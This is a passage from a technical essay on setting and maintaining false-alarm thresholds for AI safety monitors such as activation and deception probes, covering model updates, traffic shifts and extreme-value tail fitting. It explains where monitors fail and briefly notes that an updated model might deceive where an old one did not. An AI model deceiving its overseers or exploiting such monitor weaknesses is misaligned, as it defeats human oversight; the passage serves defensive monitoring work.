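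Nine of the ten large increases were in comparisons that started from a base model, which hasn't been trained as an assistant. In the eight comparisons that started from a model already trained as an assistant, as deployed assistants are, only two FPRs changed by a factor of two or more. The two groups also used different prompt formats, so the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) measured how model updates affected the AUROC of four kinds of monitor on two models. After quantisation, which stores a model's weights with less numerical precision, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in only 1.9% of cases. It fell that much in 43% of cases after fine-tuning with adapters, which are small added sets of weights, and in 54% after fine-tuning a quantised model. Monitors for private information were the most fragile, and monitors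 for refusals were the least fragile.

These results show which updates are likely to damage a probe's ranking, but not whether its threshold is still valid. None of Shire and Kim's 18 comparisons would count as a failure by Duan's criteria, not even the one where the FPR reached 15%. A threshold therefore needs checking after quantisation too.

The simplest check is to run the stored benign prompts through the new model and count the alarms. Across 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer, this check detected 93.6% of the cases in which the FPR had doubled or halved, and gave a needless warning in 11.4% of the others. A check based on AUROC detected only 1.9% of the doublings and halvings.

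If the count has changed, the operator can use the new scores to set a new threshold. In the nine comparisons where Shire and Kim tried this, the average FPR returned to within 2% of its target. Recall doesn't always recover. For the Mistral base model in the table, it was 35.1% at the new threshold, down from 39.6% before the update.

Duan proposes a different repair, which converts the new model's activations to resemble the old ones so that the old probe works on them. It restored AUROC in all 111 cases that needed repair. But Shire and Kim tried two versions of this repair on the same nine comparisons, and the FPR was still off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all nine with one version and in six with the other. An operator who uses this repair should also set a new threshold.

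The operator should repeat the check for each important group. After the Phi update, the FPR on ordinary benign prompts was 1.2 times the old rate, but the probe flagged 2.2 times as many harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The operator should also repeat the check when the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before every conversation) changes, because this too can change the activations.

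These probes read only prompts, which stay the same after a model update. A deception probe reads the model's responses, and a new model writes different ones. The operator should have the new model answer the stored requests again and score those answers. Someone also has to check the highest-scoring answers, since the new model might deceive where the old one did not.

### When the traffic changes

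Stored prompts can't reveal a change in users, so the operator needs a fresh sample of traffic after launching in a new country or adding a feature that attracts different work.

A change in the daily flag rate can be the first sign, but it has several possible causes. Suppose a detector normally flags 10,000 of a service's 1,000,000 daily conversations, about 1% of them true cases, and the number rises to 13,000. The operator can first re-score the stored control set. If its flag rate has risen too, the model or the detector has probably changed. If not, reviewers can read 200 of the new alarms chosen at random:

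- If about 1% are true cases, as before, there are now about 12,900 false alarms a day, up from 9,900. The benign traffic has changed, and the threshold needs recalibrating.
- If 25% are true cases, there are about 9,750 false alarms, nearly the same as before. The extra alarms come from a rise in true cases, and the threshold should stay where it is.

With 200 reviews, the second estimate has a margin of about 6 percentage points, or between about 9,000 and 10,500 false alarms. That is precise enough to tell the two explanations apart. Comparing flag rates by language, task and user group can show where the change began.

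Raising the threshold until the flag rate returns to 1% would be a mistake in the second case, because the detector would catch a smaller share of true cases just as they became more common. Shire and Kim measured this effect with a method that flags the same share of unlabelled traffic before and after a model update. When harmful prompts stayed at 1% of traffic, the FPR stayed close to its target. When their share rose to 5%, the FPR fell to 12–31% of the target, and recall on one of the two datasets fell from 37–42% before the update to 21–23%. When their share rose to 25%, recall on that dataset was at most 5%.

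## Estimating rates too small to observe

Suppose a team needs a false-positive rate (FPR) of 0.001% but has only 1,000 benign scores. If the team sets the threshold at the largest score, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 0.3% on the FPR. The team can set the threshold higher, but the scores don't show how quickly the tail falls beyond the largest one.

Suppose the largest score is 4.1, and consider two populations it might have come from. In the first, no benign response scores above 4.2. The second is the same except that 0.05% of benign responses score 50. A sample of 1,000 from the second population has a 61% chance of containing none of those responses, in which case it can't be distinguished from a sample from the first. At a threshold of 5, the FPR is zero in the first population and 0.05% in the second, which is 50 times the target.

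*Extreme Binary Classification* (Gruffaz, Fawad and Nevalainen, 2026) points out that guarantees based on observed ranks are too weak at very low false-positive rates for the same reason. With 1,000 benign scores, a threshold at the largest score meets a limit of 0.001% with only about 1% confidence. To make a stronger guarantee from the same scores, the team has to assume something about the shape of the tail.

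### Why a bell curve fitted to the bulk fails

The simplest assumption is that all benign scores follow a normal distribution. The team computes their mean and standard deviation and sets the threshold 4.26 standard deviations above the mean, since 0.001% of scores in a normal distribution are higher than that. But the mean and standard deviation depend mostly on ordinary scores, and two distributions can match in that range and still differ enormously in the tail.

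Suppose the scores really follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp central peak and falls off exponentially on both sides. The table shows what happens if the team fits a normal curve with the correct mean and standard deviation.

| Nominal FPR | Threshold, in standard deviations above the mean | True FPR | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64 | 4.9% | 1.0 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 1.9% | 1.9 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 0.63% | 6.3 |
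| 0.01% | 3.72 | 0.26% | 26 |
| 0.001% | 4.26 | 0.12% | 120 |

A check at the 95th percentile would make the normal curve look excellent. At 0.001% it is wrong by a factor of 120.

In *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity*, Pugh, Fosdick and colleagues (2024) found large errors at a much less extreme target, an FPR of 0.5%. They set thresholds for two COVID-19 antibody tests using 445 blood samples without the antibodies. Thresholds from a normal curve fitted to the mean and standard deviation flagged about 3% of those samples on one test and 1% on the other. Thresholds based on the median and a median-based measure of spread flagged 9% and 15%. Outliers hardly affect the median, which is why statisticians often prefer it, but here the outliers are the false alarms. Pugh and colleagues measured these rates on the same samples that set the thresholds,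 so a change in population can't explain the errors.

### Fitting only the tail

Extreme value theory offers a better-founded assumption. It became widely used for problems such as floods and extreme rainfall, where engineers must plan for events larger than any on record. Its peaks-over-threshold method fits a curve to only the highest values. Below, "cutoff" means the score where the fit begins, and "threshold" still means the score that raises an alarm.

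1. Choose a high cutoff u, such as the 99th percentile of the benign scores. Let ζ be the share of scores above it.
2. Subtract u from each of those scores to get the excesses.
3. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the excesses, usually by maximum likelihood, which means finding the parameters that make the observed excesses most probable.
4. Use the fitted curve to find the threshold for the target rate p.

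The generalised Pareto distribution gives the probability that an excess is larger than x:

P(excess > x) = (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The choice of this curve has a mathematical basis. For a wide range of distributions, the excesses approach this form as the cutoff rises, whatever the bulk looks like. The scale σ is in the same units as the scores and describes how far they spread above the cutoff. The shape ξ describes how the tail falls:

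- If ξ is negative, the tail ends at a highest possible score, u + σ/|ξ|.
- If ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−x/σ), an exponential tail. Raising the threshold by a fixed amount always cuts the FPR by the same factor.
- If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy. Each further rise in the threshold cuts the FPR by a smaller factor than the last.

A benign response raises a false alarm at threshold x if it scores above u and its excess is larger than x − u. The FPR is therefore ζ × (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ). Setting this equal to p and solving for x gives

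x = u + (σ/ξ)[(p/ζ)^(−ξ) − 1]

or x = u + σ × ln(ζ/p) when ξ is zero.

Suppose the 99th percentile of the benign scores is 2.0, so u = 2.0 and ζ = 0.01, and the fitted scale is 0.5. The table gives the threshold for three targets and three shapes.

| Shape ξ | Threshold for 0.1% | Threshold for 0.01% | Threshold for 0.001% | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 2.92 | 3.50 | 3.87 | 4.5 |
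| 0 | 3.15 | 4.30 | 5.45 | none |
| 0.2 | 3.46 | 5.78 | 9.45 | none |

At a target FPR of 0.1%, the three thresholds are close together, but at 0.001% the highest is well over twice the lowest. If the team assumes ξ is zero and sets the threshold at 5.45 when ξ is really 0.2, the FPR is 0.013%, or 13 times the target. If ξ is −0.2, no benign response can score above 4.5, so raising the threshold from 4.5 to 5.45 lowers recall without preventing any false positives.

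The shape also depends on the scale of the scores. A probe score mapped to the range from 0 to 1 cannot exceed 1, while the weighted sum behind it may have no upper limit. An extrapolated threshold above 1 on the mapped scale would therefore never raise an alarm. The team should decide which of the two to fit before seeing the results.

### Why the shape is hard to estimate

Only the excesses are informative about ξ. *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) gives the large-sample variance of the maximum-likelihood estimate, which implies a standard error of about (1 + ξ)/√m for m excesses. With 10,000 benign scores and a cutoff at the 99th percentile, m is 100. If the true ξ is zero, the standard error is about 0.1, so estimates from −0.2 to 0.2 would be unsurprising.

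The estimate of σ tends to err in the opposite direction, which offsets part of the error. Even so, the estimated threshold for a 0.001% FPR would typically fall between about 3.7 and 7.2, when the correct value is 5.45. A threshold of 3.7 would have a true FPR of about 0.03%, more than 30 times the target.

Lowering the cutoff gives more excesses but brings in scores that don't belong to the tail. Belzile and Davison review more than 40 methods for choosing the cutoff and conclude that none is entirely satisfactory. In most data the bulk merges into the tail gradually, so no single cutoff is correct.

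The study applied most of these methods to summer rainfall in Padua from 1878 to 2016. Methods that fit a generalised Pareto distribution chose cutoffs from 13.6 mm, with 663 rainy days above it, to 53.1 mm, with 34. Their estimates of the daily rainfall to expect once a century still ranged only from 108 to 125 mm. Methods built mostly on an estimator that assumes a heavy tail gave estimates from 48 to 348 mm. The record covers 139 summers, so these estimates hardly went beyond the data.

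A high cutoff doesn't remove the bias completely. In theory, ξ approaches 0 for normal data as the cutoff rises, but Belzile and Davison note that it does so extremely slowly, and fits to normal data give a negative ξ in practice. A generalised Pareto tail that matches a normal curve's local shape at the 99th percentile has a ξ of about −0.13. It puts the threshold for a 0.001% FPR at 4.05 standard deviations instead of 4.26, so the true FPR is about 2.5 times the target. More data from the same distribution would not correct this unless the team also raised the cutoff.

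With small samples, some researchers fix ξ instead of estimating it. Pugh and colleagues set it to zero, which makes the threshold less variable but assumes an exponential tail. They tested this on simulated data, where they knew the correct threshold for a 0.5% FPR. On data modelled on one antibody test, fitting the tail to the top 10% of 200 benign scores gave a threshold that was almost exactly right on average, and clearly better than the plain percentile. On data modelled on the other test, the fitted threshold was too low by an average of 3.0 units with both 50 and 200 benign scores. The assumed shape was probably wrong there, since four times as much data didn't reduce the error. With 200 scores, the plain percentile was too low by 1.8 units, although it varied more from sample to sample.

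### Checking a fit

The team can check the fit by repeating it at several cutoffs. If the generalised Pareto form holds above u, it also holds above any higher cutoff v, with the same ξ and a scale of σ + ξ(v − u). In the example with ξ = 0.2, moving the cutoff from 2.0 to 2.5 should raise the scale from 0.5 to 0.6. The team should also compare the extrapolated thresholds, since it will use those. Agreement across cutoffs is weaker evidence than it looks, because every fit includes the same highest scores. Belzile and Davison add that a stable plot of the estimates across cutoffs doesn't show that the curve fits well, and recommend separately comparing the fitted and observed values in the upper tail.

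Held-out data provide a more independent check, but only at rates that the held-out sample can measure. Suppose the true ξ is zero, and the team tests its threshold for 0.1% on 10,000 new benign scores. The correct threshold, 3.15, would flag about 10 of them. The threshold from a fit with ξ = −0.2 would flag about 16, and the one from a fit with ξ = 0.2 about 5. A count that averages 10 often varies between 5 and 16 by chance, so all three fits could easily pass this test, even though their thresholds for 0.001% are 3.87 (ξ = −0.2), 5.45 (ξ = 0) and 9.45 (ξ = 0.2).

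The team should also compute a confidence interval for the threshold. The usual interval, the estimate plus or minus two standard errors, works poorly because the errors have a long tail on the high side. A bootstrap, which refits the curve to many resampled data sets, can capture this asymmetry. If several scores come from one conversation, the bootstrap should resample whole conversations rather than individual scores.

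It helps to decide in advance when not to extrapolate. *permApprox* (2026), a method for estimating very small p-values in permutation tests, tries a series of cutoffs and extrapolates only if one passes its selection rule. Otherwise, it reports the observed proportion. A team setting a threshold could adopt the same rule and, if no cutoff passes, report only the rate that its ranked scores support.

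Another option is to assume a parametric shape for the ROC curve. Li and Yu (2026), in *Design-based causal inference for ROC curves*, assume the curve is roughly a power law near zero, but they study randomised experiments rather than monitors and still need many observations in the tail.

### A classifier that should miss almost nothing

Gruffaz and colleagues (October 2026) apply extreme value theory to classifiers that must miss almost no true cases, such as cancers in a screening programme. They want a miss rate well below 1/n, where n is the number of true cases available for training. A monitor with a strict limit on false alarms could use the same method with the two classes swapped.

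To set a monitor's threshold, the method would add a safety margin to the largest of n benign scores. It treats roughly the √n highest scores as the tail and uses a statistical test to decide whether ξ is zero or negative. If ξ is negative, the threshold is the estimated highest possible score. If ξ is zero, the margin is a multiple of the average excess.

With 10,000 benign scores from the example above and ξ = 0, their rule of thumb gives a multiple of about 6.1 and a margin of about 3.1. The largest score would typically be about 4.6, so the threshold would be about 7.7. Its true FPR would be roughly 1 in 8 million, far lower than the 1 in 10,000 that the method has to beat, and recall would be lower as a result.

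Gruffaz and colleagues assume that the tail is not heavy, because a heavy tail might require a margin so wide that the classifier would be useless. That explains why they need the assumption, but it isn't evidence that it holds. Their proof also requires the tail to approach the generalised Pareto form quickly, which rules out some common distributions, including the log-normal. They describe these conditions as "difficult, and in some cases impossible, to verify in practice" and present the theory mainly as motivation for the method.

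In simulations, where the true distribution was known, the method reportedly met its limit. On real data sets, it compared well with existing methods on the number of negatives correctly dismissed for each true case missed. The real-data tests could show that the method is useful, but not that it achieved the intended miss rate, because the largest group of true cases was only 492 fraudulent card payments. Even a classifier that missed none of them would have an upper limit of 0.6% on its miss rate, and the intended rate was well below 1 in 492, or 0.2%.

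The method is also sensitive to labelling errors, because the threshold starts from the most extreme example. In a monitor's control set, one undetected deceptive response with a very high score could raise the threshold too high for other responses to reach.

### One false alarm per million multiplications

*Calibrating the Checksum* (Khosla, October 2026) extrapolates much further, with far more data. Its detector looks for computer chips that silently return wrong answers when multiplying matrices, so the benign items are correct multiplications. The detector computes the sum of each row of the result in two ways, which would agree if the arithmetic were exact. Rounding makes the two sums differ slightly even on healthy hardware, so the detector raises an alarm only if the difference in some row exceeds a threshold.

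The target was at most one false alarm per million multiplications. Each multiplication has 4,096 rows, and any of them can raise the alarm. If the rows are independent, the rate per row has to be

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^(1/4096) ≈ 2.44 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about 2.4 in 10 billion. Khosla collected about 80 million rows from healthy multiplications, so the target was some 50 times lower than one alarm in the whole data set.

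Khosla planned in advance to fit the tail at three cutoffs, and to call the extrapolation untrustworthy if the resulting thresholds differed by more than a factor of two. The fit at the 95th percentile turned out to be impossible, because the software had saved only the 64 largest differences from each multiplication. The other two gave:

| Cutoff | Shape ξ (95% interval) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
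| 99th percentile | −0.078 (−0.080 to −0.076) | 3.14 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 99.9th percentile | −0.053 (−0.060 to −0.047) | 3.34 × 10⁻⁶ |

The thresholds differ by only 6%, but the tail is so steep that similar thresholds can have very different false-alarm rates. Khosla adopted the lower threshold, which would produce about 16 false alarms per million multiplications according to the second fit. The planned test allowed the thresholds to differ by a factor of two, so it was much too lenient. The intervals for ξ also don't overlap, which suggests that the tail above the 99th percentile doesn't follow a single generalised Pareto curve. The rise of ξ towards zero at the higher cutoff resembles the slow convergence of normal data.

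There is also direct evidence that the false-alarm rate may be too high. In an earlier run of 2,000 healthy multiplications, the largest difference was 3.25 × 10⁻⁶, which is above the adopted threshold and therefore a false alarm. If the true rate were one in a million, a run of that size would contain a false alarm only about 0.2% of the time. Even if none of the 20,000 multiplications collected for the fit exceeded the threshold, one false alarm in 22,000 would have a probability of only about 2% at that rate. The false alarm also weakens the case for taking some reassurance, as Khosla does, from the threshold's position between the largest differences in two earlier runs, because it is the higher of those differences.

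Khosla checked whether the rows were independent by counting how many in each multiplication exceeded the 99th percentile. The variance of these counts was 98.5% of what independent rows would give. As Khosla acknowledges, this doesn't establish independence deep in the tail. The target doesn't require independence, because under any pattern of dependence the rate per multiplication is at most 4,096 times the rate per row, and that product is one in a million. The result does depend on the assumed shape of the tail, which no feasible test could confirm at the target rate. Even with no alarms, 20,000 multiplications would support an upper limit of only 150 per million.

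The threshold also applies only to the conditions Khosla measured: one model of graphics chip, one number format, and randomly generated matrices of one size.

### Benign inputs absent from the sample

Every fit described so far assumes that scores beyond the observed range come from the same kinds of input as the scores within it. Real benign traffic is a mixture of different kinds of input, and the scores of a rare kind can have a different tail.

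Suppose one benign conversation in 20,000 is a rehearsal for a play about a con artist, and a deception probe gives each of these a score of about 8. A control set of 10,000 conversations has a 61% chance of containing none of them. In that case, the team fits the scores it has, finds that ξ is zero, and sets the threshold at 5.45 for an FPR of 0.001%. Even if the fit is perfect for every other conversation, the rehearsals add 0.005 percentage points, so the true FPR is 0.006%. A service with 1,000,000 benign conversations a day would have about 60 false alarms a day instead of 10.

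Trying another cutoff or bootstrapping can't reveal the problem, because both reuse a sample that contains no rehearsals. A held-out sample of 10,000 would probably contain none either. The only remedies are to collect a larger sample or to search deliberately for unusual benign inputs.

### Extrapolating, abstaining or collecting more

Extrapolation saves a lot of data only if a team accepts a much less certain threshold. To estimate the tail's shape parameter ξ to within about 0.04, the team needs 2,500 excesses, which takes 250,000 benign scores with a cutoff at the 99th percentile. With about 300,000 scores and no alarms, it could support an FPR of 0.001% without assuming any shape for the tail.

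How far the team extrapolates matters more than which method it uses. The team can partly check an extrapolation from 0.1% to 0.05% against nearby scores, but one from 0.1% to 0.001% depends almost entirely on ξ. If the team must extrapolate that far, it can use the upper end of the threshold's confidence interval instead of the best estimate. In the example with 100 excesses, this raises the threshold from 5.45 to about 7.2, which lowers recall and still offers no protection against unseen kinds of input.

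Extrapolation is easiest to justify when the team can test the result soon afterwards. A service with 1,000,000 conversations a day can run the monitor at the extrapolated threshold without acting on its alarms. Reviewers need to read only the flagged conversations, since an unflagged conversation can't be a false positive. If the fit is right, they will find about ten false alarms in a day. That count gives a 95% upper limit on the FPR of about 0.0017%, assuming the conversations are independent. If ξ was really 0.2, they will find about 130 false alarms. The team therefore uses the fit to choose a threshold to test and bases its FPR claim on the count.

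A team without that much traffic should usually avoid making the claim. It can report the limit its data support, such as 0.3% from 1,000 scores, and send flagged responses to a second check instead of acting on them automatically. This is especially important when an alarm blocks a user or stops an agent, because an error in ξ would then cause harm before anyone counted the false alarms.
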